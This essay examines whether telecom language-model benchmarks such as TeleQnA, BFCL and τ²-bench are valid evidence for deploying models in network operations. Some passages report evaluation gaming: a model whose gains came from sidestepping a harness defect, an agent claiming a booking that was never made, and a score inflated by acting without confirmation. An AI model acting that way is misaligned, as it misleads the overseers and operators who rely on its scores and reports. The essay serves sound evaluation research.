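# Domain-Specific Benchmarks as Evidence of Language Model Reliability in Technical Deployments

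## What a benchmark score measures and what a deployment claim needs

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the results. General benchmarks cover things like school subjects, programming and everyday reasoning. Domain-specific benchmarks draw on one field, such as medicine, cloud computing or telecommunications, and organisations in that field often look at the scores when they choose a model. They assume that a public benchmark is a fair stand-in for the job they have in mind. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) call this assumption perilous in *BenchBrowser*.

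Telecommunications is a good field for examining that assumption because its benchmarks vary so much. The GSMA, the trade body of mobile operators, runs a public leaderboard of seven benchmarks (GSMA, 2026). Powell's *GSMA Open-Telco LLM Benchmarks ranks frontier AI models for Telco AI* describes an earlier set of five, whose tasks range from multiple-choice questions about technical standards, through fault diagnosis, to writing network configurations from plain-language requests. Middle East AI News' *Khalifa University announces new telecom AI model benchmarks* presents such scores as a better basis for deployment decisions than vendors' claims. Operators already use AI agents (models that work through a task in several steps using software tools) to find faults and recommend actions. They hope eventually to let agents carry out changes without human involvement, according to Pearce's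 *Autonomous networks are one thing* (2026). The GSMA reports that network operations account for 16% of the industry's generative AI deployments so far.

A hypothetical mobile network operator must decide whether to let a model diagnose faults in its network and change settings to repair them. The vendor shows the operator that the model scored 90% on a benchmark of 100 fault-finding items. The operator needs to know what that score is evidence for.

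### How the number comes about

An item is one question or task in a benchmark. Its answer key is the stored answer, action or final state that counts as correct. A grader, which can be a program, a person or a second language model (called an LLM judge), marks each output as pass or fail. The harness is the software that gives the items to the model, runs any tools the model calls and records the results. The score is usually the share of items passed.

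Here is an invented benchmark question. Phones drop their calls when they move from cell 17 to cell 18, although the signal is strong in both. Is the most likely cause (a) a power failure at cell 18, (b) the absence of cell 18 from cell 17's neighbour list, (c) a flat phone battery or (d) an expired SIM card? A cell may hand a moving phone over only to the cells on its neighbour list, so the correct answer is (b). The grader only has to compare letters, and a model that guesses at random will be right a quarter of the time.

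In tool calling, by contrast, the model outputs a function name with arguments, and software runs the function. An item about the same fault might supply a simulated network, the functions `list_neighbours(cell)` and `add_neighbour(cell, neighbour)`, and an instruction to stop the dropped calls. The model would have to produce `add_neighbour(cell=17, neighbour=18)`. If it swapped the two numbers, the call would run without an error but change the wrong cell's list and leave the fault in place.

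Marking is harder too. The grader could compare the model's call with a stored call, or it could check the simulated network afterwards for cell 18 on the list. If the model sensibly reads the current list before adding to it, a grader that accepts exactly one call will return a false fail, a correct output marked wrong. A grader that checks only the model's closing message ("cell 18 is now on the list") can return a false pass, a wrong output marked correct, if the model never made the call. Anthropic's engineering guidance on testing agents therefore separates the transcript, the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. For example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

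A tool-calling score also depends partly on the harness. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, lists the design of the software around the model and the setup of the isolated test environment among the extra problems of evaluating agents. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a newer model that scored better than its predecessor on a task involving database queries. The newer model tended to cap the number of rows each query returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Much of the improvement disappeared once an engineer repaired the harness.

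### Reliability and average accuracy

Even when graded without error, a benchmark score is an average, but the operator wants to know whether the model is reliable, meaning that it performs correctly and predictably over repeated use and in varied conditions, and that its failures do limited harm. This breakdown follows Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* identifies four recurring concerns in the practices of aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and process control, and proposes metrics for them.

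Consistency means getting the same result from the same task under the same conditions. If the model reads an alarm log and attributes the fault to a neighbour list, it should do so again when it rereads the log. Robustness means holding up under changes that shouldn't matter, such as when an engineer words the request differently, a database returns its columns in another order, or a tool times out. Predictability means knowing when the model is likely to fail. If its stated confidence drops on the cases it gets wrong, the operator can send those cases to an engineer. The remaining part is safety, which Rabanser and colleagues use narrowly to mean limiting the operational harm that failures cause, excluding deliberate attacks.

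For systems that act on their surroundings or retain memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability. Roughly, recoverability is whether the operator can undo a mistake, and governability is whether the operator can still direct or stop the system. Both matter for a model that changes network settings.

Average accuracy hides these differences, so two models with the same score can need different safeguards. For example, two models might both average 90% when the vendor runs the 100 items ten times. Model A passes the same 90 items every time and always fails the same ten, all of which concern one manufacturer's radio equipment. Model B fails each item about one time in ten, with no pattern. The operator can avoid using A on that manufacturer's equipment. A similar restriction wouldn't work for B, which might fail on any repair, but the operator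 could run B several times on each fault and take the majority diagnosis. That would not help with A, because it fails the same items every time.

The average also counts every failure equally. On 22 February 2024, AT&T made a change to its US mobile network that contained an equipment configuration error. The resulting outage affected more than 125 million devices, blocked more than 92 million voice calls and prevented more than 25,000 calls to emergency call centres, according to the Benton Institute's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings*. Full recovery took at least 12 hours. This case comes from ordinary network engineering, but the operator is considering giving a model the same kind of task, a configuration change. On a 100-item benchmark, a mistake like that would lower the score by one point, the same as a badly formatted answer. *Reliability Engineering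 for AI Systems* describes it as common for agents to have mostly benign failures and some catastrophic ones.

Rabanser and colleagues call all four parts of reliability independent of capability. That seems too strong for models with very high scores, because a model that passes 99.9% of its attempts has very little room to be inconsistent on those items. A high pass rate does not limit the severity of failures in the same way, since the one failure in a thousand can still take the network down.

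### From score to decision

Psychologists and educational testers have long studied validity, which is the extent to which a test score supports the conclusions people draw from it. Three kinds of validity matter most here, and *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies them to language models.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The operator's 90% might come from skill at diagnosing faults or from recall of textbook passages that resemble the questions.

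Content validity is how well the items cover the different parts of the ability or job the benchmark is meant to test. Diddee and colleagues searched a large pool of public benchmark items for programming tasks and found far fewer for Go than for Python, so a high "programming" score may largely reflect skill in Python. Similarly, a telecom benchmark could include many radio faults but almost no faults in the cables and switches that connect the masts to the rest of the network.

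Predictive validity is how well scores forecast results in later real use. Do models with higher scores go on to repair more faults?

These are different questions about one score. Michael Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) gives them an order by treating validation as the checking of an argument. On this view, people validate a particular interpretation or use of a test's scores, not the test itself. A telecom benchmark might be good enough for choosing a study aid for trainees but far from good enough for letting a model change live settings. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, names four inferences that lead from performance to decision: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications. They apply to the operator as follows.

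| Step | What has to be true | Evidence that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: the marks are right | The 90 passes were correct and the 10 fails were wrong | Construction records; expert audits of answer keys and graders |
| Generalisation: the score would hold on other items of the same kind | The model would pass about 90% of fresh items written in the same way | Contamination experiments; repeated runs; sampling statistics |
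| Extrapolation: the score carries over to the real job | The model would do about as well on the operator's own faults, equipment and tools | Experiments that vary the task; comparisons between benchmarks; field trials |
| Implications: the decision follows | The benefit outweighs the cost of the wrong changes the model will make | Incident records; calculations of how much testing a low failure rate needs |

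Examiners who test people sort their evidence in much the same way. *Validation of educational assessments* classifies item wording and rater training as evidence about scoring, and sampling strategy and sample size as evidence about generalisation.

The step to fresh items of the same kind is the one that statistics handles best. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together are enough for it. The items must be independent of the model, which contamination (a model's exposure to test items, answers or close variants) can destroy. They must be independent draws from a single population of possible items. And there must be enough of them. How many is enough depends on the standard error, a measure of how much a score would bounce around if the benchmark's authors drew a new set of items each time. For pass-or-fail items, Miller (2024),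 in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of items passed and n is the number of items. For 90 passes out of 100 this is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 84% to about 96%. In terms of failures, the operator's evidence is compatible with anything from 4 to 16 wrong answers per hundred items, a fourfold range, before any question about the real network comes up.

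Even this can be too optimistic when items are related. If ten items concern the same alarm log, a model that misreads the log may fail all ten, so together they carry less information than ten items about separate faults. On a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for such clusters made the standard error about three times as large. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed. NIST, the US standards agency, analyzed results from 22 language models using generalized linear mixed models, which can allow for differences in difficulty between items. It reported that in many cases this method measured the uncertainty more precisely.

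No comparable formula covers the step from the benchmark to the real job. The best-studied precedent comes from image recognition, where, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, Recht and colleagues rebuilt the photograph-classification benchmark ImageNet using its original procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. A benchmark can thus be a decent guide to which of two models is better without reliably predicting how often either will fail, which is what the operator's decision depends on. There is little direct evidence from telecoms. GSMA's *Addressing the AI Accuracy Gap* mentions real-world trials in which models suggested "fixes" that would have worsened packet loss, the share of data that never arrives. It gives no count of such cases, and the models it names are of the GPT-4 generation, so it shows that the failure can happen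 but gives little indication of how often it happens now.

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on the consequences of the errors, which a benchmark score doesn't measure. An error rate of one in ten could be tolerable if the model only suggests diagnoses and an engineer checks each one, since a wrong suggestion may waste 15 minutes. It almost certainly isn't tolerable if the model changes settings unaided. Freiesleben and Zezulka also require that a decision rule have no harmful effects on the system as a whole. A model controlling thousands of cells could violate this requirement by making the same mistake in all of them within minutes.

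Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains that one good study for each step of Kane's scheme may not complete the argument, because the studies may concern different things. The vendor's benchmark covers a bare model answering questions. A field study might cover a finished product with its own tools and instructions, used by an engineer who approves every change. Even if both studies were sound, neither would have tested the product changing settings with nobody checking. The field study would be good evidence for supervised use, but the 90% benchmark score would add nothing to that evidence, because the field study tested the product directly.

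## How question-answering benchmarks in technical fields are built

Benchmark builders in technical fields often have a language model write questions from documents, then filter out the bad ones. Few telecom engineers, for example, have time to write thousands of exam questions, and writing wrong answers that another engineer would find plausible is even harder. The reliability of the resulting scores depends largely on the filtering.

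*TeleQnA* (Maatouk, Ayed and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first benchmark of language models' telecom knowledge, with 10,000 multiple-choice questions. *Enhancing Confidence Estimation in Telco LLMs via Twin-Pass CoT-Ensembling* (2026) lists TeleQnA as part of the GSMA's test suite, so operators still see scores that depend on it.

### From 25,000 pages to 10,000 questions

The team that built TeleQnA, most of them at Huawei's research centre in Paris, collected about 25,000 pages of open-access text. They randomly sampled technical specifications from several standards bodies, including 3GPP, the partnership that writes the specifications for mobile networks. They favoured research articles that had been cited often over the previous 15 years, and added material that telecom professionals recommended. Of the benchmark's 10,000 questions, 6,500 come from research papers, books and surveys,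 3,000 from standards and summaries of standards, and 500 from a dictionary of terms that the team compiled. A TeleQnA score therefore mainly reflects performance on questions from research literature, which may not be clear to an operator from the phrase "telecom knowledge".

GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, wrote the questions. The team gave it one segment of a document at a time and asked for multiple-choice questions that would make sense without the document, each with a marked answer and an explanation. A second copy of GPT-3.5 checked each question by answering it with access to the segment and the options, but not the marked answer. The team kept the questions for which it picked the marked answer and dropped the rest.

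This check should remove many questions whose marked answer has no support in the text. It is less effective against mistakes that both copies make, since a model that misreads a clause while writing a question may well misread it again while checking. It also discards sound questions that GPT-3.5 could not answer when given the relevant passage, which probably biases the benchmark towards questions that need only careful reading.

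Simple programs then matched abbreviations to their definitions and deleted questions that mentioned a figure. They also shuffled the options, because GPT-3.5 tended to put the correct answer first.

Human review began only at this stage. A telecom expert read each surviving question with its options, explanation and source passage, and checked that the question, the options and the marked answer were correct. The question also had to stand on its own, which ruled out, for example, a question about the experimental results of one proposed algorithm. To find duplicates, the team converted every question into an embedding (a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings) and grouped the embeddings into clusters. Human reviewers then went through each cluster, removed duplicates and checked quality again. The stated aims of these reviews did not include judging whether a working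 engineer would ever need the answer.

Maatouk and colleagues acknowledge that some of the remaining questions have more than one defensible answer. Their example concerns the energy advantages of putting a data centre on a high-altitude platform, a station that floats or flies in the stratosphere. The marked answer is that it saves cooling energy and harvests solar energy. Another option is that it uses renewable energy and offsets carbon emissions. The team accept that this is also a real advantage, but consider the marked answer more informative because it reflects the cold at that height. They removed some questions like this and deliberately kept others to test whether a model can tell a better answer from a good one. This is a legitimate test, but a model that picks the renewable-energy option is marked wrong for a true answer. The paper doesn't report how many such questions there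 are, so a reader can't tell how much of a score depends on them. It also doesn't report how many questions each stage removed or how often two experts agreed.

### What experts find when they check generated questions

*TeleTables* (Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about the tables in 3GPP specifications, shares three authors with TeleQnA but, unlike TeleQnA, reports how many questions survived each stage of checking. Automatic filtering, including a validator much like TeleQnA's, cut 3,000 generated questions to 1,412. Eight experts on 3GPP standards then accepted 817 of those, or 58%. Not all of the other 42% were wrong, because the experts also rejected questions that no specialist would plausibly ask. The pipeline also deliberately sent them some doubtful questions. Even allowing for this, a model's approval was clearly a poor substitute for expert review.

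The most informative audit comes from public health. *Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 8,090 questions that a team at the UK Health Security Agency built from 687 government guidance documents. A language model wrote each question with one correct option and six wrong ones. To test whether a second model could filter out bad questions, the team first had two experts label 150 questions from an early, error-prone version of the pipeline. The possible labels were valid question, ambiguous wording, ambiguous options, wrong marked answer, and several equally good answers.

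The two experts agreed on 81% of the questions. That sounds high, but reviewers who call nearly everything valid will agree most of the time whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each label. Harris and colleagues report a kappa of 0.39, which implies chance agreement of about 69%. The experts thus achieved only 12 of the 31 percentage points of agreement available beyond chance. They found it hard to say how much ambiguity a valid question may contain, and when a tempting wrong option becomes an equally good answer. This is the same difficulty that Maatouk and colleagues describe, so an expert's approval of a TeleQnA question is also partly a matter of judgement.

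A third expert helped settle the disagreements, and the team compared the settled labels with the filter's. The filter would in theory have cut the share of invalid questions from about 16% to about 8%. But it flagged 44% of the questions, so out of every 100 it would have discarded about 32 good ones to catch 11 or 12 bad ones. This waste is acceptable when a model can easily write replacements, although the filter might remove the hardest questions along with the bad ones.

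The finished benchmark is better than the early sample. Reviewers checked 800 of its questions and estimated that 5.5% were invalid or ambiguous, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.1% to 7.3%. Harris and colleagues credit most of the improvement to better instructions and a newer question-writing model, and less to the filter. In most of the invalid questions, an option marked wrong was as good as the one marked correct. A perfect model would still pass about half of these by luck, so the team put the highest achievable score at roughly 97%. If the hypothetical operator's benchmark had the same flaw, up to three of the model's ten failures could be due to flawed questions.

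Experts agree more readily when a question has a computable answer. *WirelessBench* (2026), which includes multi-step calculations about wireless networks, reports that three annotators judged 96% of 150 sampled answers correct, with a kappa of 0.87. The errors they found were mostly rounding inconsistencies and wrong signs, but one arose because the description "real-time gaming" fitted two classes of network service.

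Even flawless questions can cover less than their number suggests. In *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) generated questions for teaching, dietetics and caregiving, where large exam banks are scarce or missing. They extracted recommended practices from a guidebook, had a model write short scenes in which somebody violates one, and asked which practice was violated. Three experts reviewed 50 scenes in each field and found 96% acceptable. But the roughly 20,000 questions about teaching are based on only 36 practices, or more than 500 questions per practice. Questions about the same practice are related, like items about the same alarm log. For a model that scored 90%, the standard error would be about 0.2 percentage points if the 20,000 answers were independent, but 5 points if the model always got either all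 or none of the questions about a practice right.

### What the answer options give away

TeleQnA's published samples include a question about the size of a buffer that a phone reserves for control messages. The options are 45 megabytes, 45 kilobytes (the correct answer), 45 gigabytes, 45 terabytes and 4,500 kilobytes. Someone who had never read a 3GPP specification but knew roughly how much memory a phone has could rule out the gigabytes and terabytes, and would then have a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

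Elimination of this kind inflates scores in a predictable way. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions, and on the rest can narrow the options to m before guessing. Its expected score is

k + (1 − k) / m

With m = 2, a score of 90% corresponds to k = 80%, so the model guesses on one question in five but gets only one in ten wrong. An engineer who asks it an open question about a fault gives it no options to narrow down.

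*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models can often answer questions from popular multiple-choice benchmarks when shown only the options. It also finds that the rankings of several models change significantly when the models have to write their own answers.

Harris and colleagues saw both effects when they gave models the reviewed public-health questions without the options. OpenAI's o1 lost the least, falling 17 percentage points to 74%. GPT-4.5 had the best multiple-choice score but fell 33 points to 59%, well behind the smaller o3-mini at 70%. Some small models lost more than 60 points. Besides having no options to eliminate, a model that writes freely can add claims that contradict the guidance, and an LLM judge marked it down for those. Users will read the extra claims too, which is a reason for anyone choosing a chatbot to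 take the free-text result more seriously.

The evidence from telecom is more limited. In *Free-Text Evaluation of LLMs for 5G Domain Knowledge and Fault Analysis*, Sengupta, Chatzimiltis and colleagues (2026) removed the answer options from 100 questions taken from TeleQnA and a similar benchmark on open radio networks. Three small models answered 47% to 56% of the questions correctly. The researchers didn't test the same models on the same questions with the options included, so their result doesn't show how much the options had helped.

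Removing the answer options makes grading harder. One TeleQnA sample question asks for the main advantage of software-defined radio, which is radio equipment whose functions engineers can change by editing code. The marked answer is flexibility, and lower cost is one of the wrong options. Without the list, an engineer could defend several answers, and the grader would have to decide which to accept. Free-text questions are closer to the job, but multiple-choice answers can be marked with almost no error once the answer key is right.

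### Vendor manuals and neighbouring faults

More plausible wrong options make elimination harder. *TeleCom-Bench* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), from a team at the Chinese equipment maker ZTE, describes a systematic way to produce them. One half of the benchmark covers knowledge, and the other covers applying it in network operations. For part of the knowledge half, the team built a knowledge graph, a network of items such as devices, alarms and performance measures joined by labelled links such as "causes". Faults form chains in this graph, running from a symptom through an intermediate mechanism to a root cause and a solution.

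For the dropped calls between cells 17 and 18, a chain might lead back to a handover that never starts, then to a missing entry in the neighbour list, and end with adding the entry. A neighbouring chain might start with the same dropped calls but lead back to two nearby cells that share an identity number. The method uses a cause from a neighbouring chain as a wrong option. The model then has to reject a real cause of similar trouble, which takes more knowledge than rejecting an option such as a flat phone battery. For questions about equipment, the method creates wrong options by changing a detail such as a maximum distance, reversing the steps of a procedure or attributing one device's function to another.

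It isn't clear how much of the benchmark uses these options. The paper presents them as part of the graph method, but its summary table lists the 8,173 graph-built questions about products as open-ended and only the 9,269 questions about theory as multiple-choice. Xiao and colleagues say senior engineers reviewed the half on network operations, but for the knowledge questions they describe only automatic correction against the graph. The lack of a described expert review for those questions is a real weakness, given how many questions the experts rejected for TeleTables.

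The choice of source documents may matter more than the choice of wrong options. Xiao and colleagues used standards, textbooks and exam questions, but also product manuals, diagnostic checklists, records of past faults and customer support material. They criticise earlier telecom benchmarks for relying mainly on public standards. This criticism seems right, because a public standard sets out how a phone and a network must interact but generally leaves each manufacturer to choose its own commands, alarm names and default settings. A model could answer every question about handover rules correctly and still be unable to explain how to edit a neighbour list on the operator's equipment. A benchmark built from standards therefore has uneven content validity, since it covers the rules well but hardly tests knowledge of specific equipment.

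A vendor's manuals fill this gap only for that vendor's customers. Most of the product questions probably concern ZTE's own equipment, so an operator with another manufacturer's radios would learn little from them. No public document records which of the operator's masts have old software or an unusual antenna, so only the operator can write questions about that.

Missing knowledge also matters less if the deployed product can look things up. Ezzakri and colleagues tested models on their table questions with and without the relevant table, scoring the majority answer from 16 attempts. The general-purpose model Qwen3-32B got 39% right from memory and 93% with the table in view. A much smaller model that the team had trained further on 3GPP material did better from memory, at 58%, but reached only 65% with the table. An operator who chose between the two on a memory test would pick the smaller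 model, which would be the wrong choice if the product reliably fetched the right page before answering. The team supplied the correct table every time, so the results show the best case for a product that looks things up.

### When the source documents change

An answer key that is correct at release can be wrong two years later. Harris and colleagues removed questions based on withdrawn guidance, and in the multiple-choice prompts they told models to answer according to the guidance in force on 8 January 2025. These precautions mattered because 31% of the questions came from documents that were at least partly updated in 2024. They automated the question writing partly so that they could repeat it as the guidance changed.

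3GPP publishes its specifications in numbered releases, and TeleQnA's sample questions about those specifications name the release they come from. The answer to a question about Release 17 therefore stays correct after Release 18 appears, but the question may not be relevant to a network that uses the later release. The sample questions drawn from research papers are undated, although a paper's claim about the best available technique can become outdated faster than a standard. TeleCom-Bench, published in 2026, covers Releases 15 to 17 in its protocol questions, while TeleTables draws on Releases 18 and 19.

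If a question doesn't specify which version of a rule applies, an outdated answer key will mark the current rule wrong and the old rule correct. Of two otherwise equal models, the one with older knowledge would then score higher.

### How common these choices are

Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks gives the broadest picture of how researchers build such tests. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts contained "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model". GPT-4o mini screened these against the review's criteria, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. For each paper, one main reviewer answered a fixed list of questions. Two reviewers assessed a random sample of 46 papers and agreed moderately well, with an average of 0.52 on a variant of kappa,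 so small differences between the review's percentages mean little.

The review covers conferences up to 2024. It leaves out specialist journals and benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, so it misses many technical benchmarks. TeleQnA was published in the magazine *IEEE Network*, and the other benchmarks described above are too recent to be included. The figures therefore describe mainstream AI research. Builders of technical benchmarks borrow many of their methods from that research, but the rates in telecoms or medicine could be higher or lower.

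| Choice | Share of the 445 benchmarks | Effect on validity |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience sampling: taking items because they are easy to get | 12.3% exclusively, another 27.0% in part | Items may not represent the job |
| Reusing data from existing benchmarks | 42.6% | Old flaws carry over, and models are more likely to have seen the items |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% | Where they are missing, the step from score to job needs separate evidence |
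| Exact-match grading | 81.3% at least in part, 40.7% exclusively | Correct answers in another form can fail |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | Without them, readers can't tell a real lead from luck |

The review's recommendations give a lower figure for reuse, 38.2%, but define the category differently, as data from earlier benchmarks or human exams.

Convenience sampling can bias a benchmark in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well it handles harder numbers. A telecom certification exam could have a similar bias if it mostly covers faults with a single clear cause, since an engineer at work may face three alarms at once, two of them irrelevant.

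TeleQnA does fairly well by these standards. It used newly written questions, sampled part of its sources at random and repeated some runs to measure how much the score varied. Its main weakness, shared by over 90% of the reviewed benchmarks, is that answering its questions is not a complete task that anybody does at work. A test of knowledge will always differ somewhat from the job, and builders can at least argue that the knowledge matters for the job. Only 53.4% of the papers in the review offered any evidence that their benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure.

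## How tool-calling benchmarks are built and scored

A tool-calling benchmark gives a model a task, and a grader decides whether the model completed it. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong et al., 2026) describes how these benchmarks progressed from checking single calls to checking whole tasks, and more recently to checking whether the model followed safety rules and operating guidelines during the task. The later designs are more realistic, but they miss some errors that the earlier ones catch.

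Take a request to double the transmit power of cell 17, from 10 watts to 20. Suppose the equipment accepts power only in dBm, a logarithmic unit:

power in dBm = 10 × log₁₀(power in milliwatts)

On this scale 10 watts is 40 dBm and 20 watts is 43 dBm. The answer key holds the call `set_power(cell=17, dbm=43)`. Three models respond as follows:

- **Correct call:** `set_power(cell=17, dbm=43)`.
- **Wrong unit:** `set_power(cell=17, dbm=20)`. This sets the power to a tenth of a watt, a hundredth of what it was, so much of the cell's area would lose coverage.
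- **Another valid sequence:** `get_power(cell=17)`, which returns 40, and then `change_power(cell=17, db=3)`. Adding 3 decibels doubles the power, so the cell ends at 43 dBm.

Suppose also that `set_power` and `change_power` both return the new power. Five common grading designs would mark the three responses like this:

| Grading design | Correct call | Wrong unit | Another valid sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
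| Syntax tree: compare the written call with the stored call | Pass | Fail | False fail |
| Execution: run the call and compare what it returns | Pass | Fail | Pass if only the last result counts, otherwise a false fail |
| Final state: compare the simulated network with the intended one | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Reply phrases: look for "20 watts" in the closing message | Pass if the phrase is there | False pass if the model reports what it meant to do | Pass if the phrase is there |
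| LLM judge: have another model assess the attempt | Probably a pass | Depends on whether the judge checks the unit | Probably a pass |

### Matching and running the call

Patil, Mao and colleagues built the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard from functions and requests that experts wrote or users contributed. Their paper, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (2025), calls it the de facto standard for tool calling. Some items offer the model a single function. In others, as *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) explains, the model must choose from several functions or recognise that none fits. *LoopTool* (2025) counts 4,951 items in the leaderboard's third version, of which 3,951 are single requests.

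For single requests, the grader turns the model's call into a syntax tree, with the function's name at the top and a branch for each argument, and compares it with the answer key. Changing the order of named arguments or adding a space makes no difference, although either would make a plain text comparison fail. Types matter, as *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) notes, so a model fails if it writes 43 as text where the function requires a number. Under a grading prompt in *UniACE* (2026), modelled on the leaderboard's rules, a response fails if a call is missing or extra. Parallel calls can be in any order, but whole numbers and identifiers must match exactly.

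Because this method doesn't require a working version of each function, a benchmark can cover thousands of them. But it rejects correct answers that the benchmark's designers did not foresee. *Switchcraft* (2026) lists examples of correct calls that the leaderboard's checker marks wrong.

Running the call removes some of these false fails. *BFCL*, a guide to running part of the leaderboard in another harness, includes a sample item on the probability of exactly 5 successes in 20 attempts, each with a 0.6 chance of success. The stored call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`, which returns about 0.0013. A model could instead compute the probability of exactly 15 failures, with k=15 and p=0.4. This is the same event, so the function returns the same number. The syntax-tree method would fail the second call, while the execution method would pass it unless rounding changed the last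 digit.

Scoring by execution works well for calculations because their only purpose is to return a value. But many functions that change something return only a message such as "done". If `set_power` did that, the call with the wrong unit would return the same message as the correct call, and would pass.

### Comparing the final state

The fourth and current version of Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* adds web search, memory and sensitivity to formatting, according to the evaluation software's page. The web-search items use a live search service, so the test may differ slightly between runs made months apart. The software also counts any category a tester skips as zero in the overall score. An operator comparing two overall scores should therefore check that both come from full runs.

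The fourth version keeps a set of conversations with several user turns, in which the model works with simulated services such as a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) report in *CAREFUL-Bench*, from reading the code in the March 2026 release, that the grader keeps two copies of each service. It runs the model's calls on one copy and a stored list of reference calls on the other, and compares the copies after every user turn. It also requires the model's results so far to include every result the reference calls returned.

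Because of that extra requirement, a model can fail even when the final state is right. If `change_power` returned "raised by 3 dB" instead of the new power, the alternative sequence for cell 17 would never produce the reference result, and the model would fail the item. A model that corrects a mistake in a later turn still fails, because a conversation passes only if every turn does.

Kovalenko and Redchych also note that the grader does not penalize extra tool calls as long as the final state matches and the reference results appear. A model could delete a file and recreate it without penalty. On a real network, a model that switched cell 17 off and on again before raising its power would cut off every phone call in progress on that cell, and a grader of this type would still pass it.

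The user in these conversations is a fixed script that never answers questions. A model that asks "Shall I delete this file?" and waits has made no call in that turn, so it fails whenever the reference contains one. Kovalenko and Redchych class a call as destructive if it affects somebody else or can't be reversed, as with deleting a file, sending a message or booking a flight. In the basic category, 322 of the 734 reference turns contain at least one destructive call, and none of the references includes a request for confirmation first.

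Two of the four conversation categories are supposed to test whether a model asks when it should. In one turn of each item, the benchmark withholds a function or a necessary detail, such as which shares to buy. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, found that the grader skips this turn because the reference contains no call to compare with. A model that asks gets no credit, and a model that guesses loses the item only if the guess affects a later check. The leaderboard's maintainers once checked this turn but removed the check after eight days, saying they would instead assess what the model did after receiving the missing information. When Liu and Han added one line telling GPT-5.4 to act without asking, its official score rose by at least 13.5 points in each category they report, but its decisions about when to act did not detectably improve. An operator who wants a model to ask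 before it changes a live cell should give this part of the leaderboard little weight.

### Simulated customers and written policies

*τ-bench* (2024) replaces the script with a second language model that plays a customer and can answer questions. It covers a shop and an airline. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) checked and revised both sets of tasks and added a telecom domain.

In the shop, the agent (the model under test) receives tools, a database of 1,000 orders and a written policy. Under the policy, the agent must identify the customer first and may cancel only pending orders. Before making any change, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. The simulated customer has instructions that the agent cannot see. One customer wants to remove an air purifier from an order or, if that is impossible, to cancel the whole order, but only for a refund to a gift card.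 The agent learns these conditions gradually, as it would on a real call.

*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes two checks that the agent must pass in both domains. The final database must be correct, and the agent must have told the customer the essential facts. The second check is needed because some requests, such as asking when a parcel will arrive, don't change the database.

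Even together, the two checks only partly enforce the policy. An agent that cancels the right order without asking the customer to confirm can pass both, because it leaves the same database as an agent that asked and can give the customer the same information. And if the policy allows none of the changes a customer wants, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes the database check.

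### A phone that only the customer can touch

The telecom domain of τ²-bench concerns customers whose phones have no service, have slow or missing mobile data, or can't send picture messages. The agent has 13 tools for the company's records, including one that switches on roaming. The simulated customer has 30 tools for operating a simulated phone, including ones that show the status bar, turn off airplane mode and reseat the SIM card. The agent cannot operate the phone, so it has to diagnose the problem by asking questions and then talk the customer through the repair.

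Barres and colleagues describe this set-up as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. This means that two players act on one system, neither can observe all of it, and its next state depends on its current state and the action taken. The state includes the company's records, the phone's settings and the conversation so far. In each turn, one player sends a message or calls a tool. A transition function then determines the new state and what the players observe, and a reward function assigns the state a value from 0 to 1.

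A program composes the tasks from small faults. Each fault has three kinds of function:

- Initialisation functions create the fault, for example by turning airplane mode on.
- Solution functions are tool calls that repair it, such as turning airplane mode off.
- Assertion functions test whether the repair worked, for example by checking that the phone is connected.

The faults are divided into 15 groups, and faults that are alternatives to one another or cannot occur together belong to the same group. To make a task, the program picks at most one fault from each of several groups and joins their functions. It then creates the faults, applies the solutions and confirms that every assertion holds. It also confirms that the task stays unsolved until the last solution function has run. Every task therefore has at least one working solution, which expert review cannot guarantee for the questions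 in TeleQnA.

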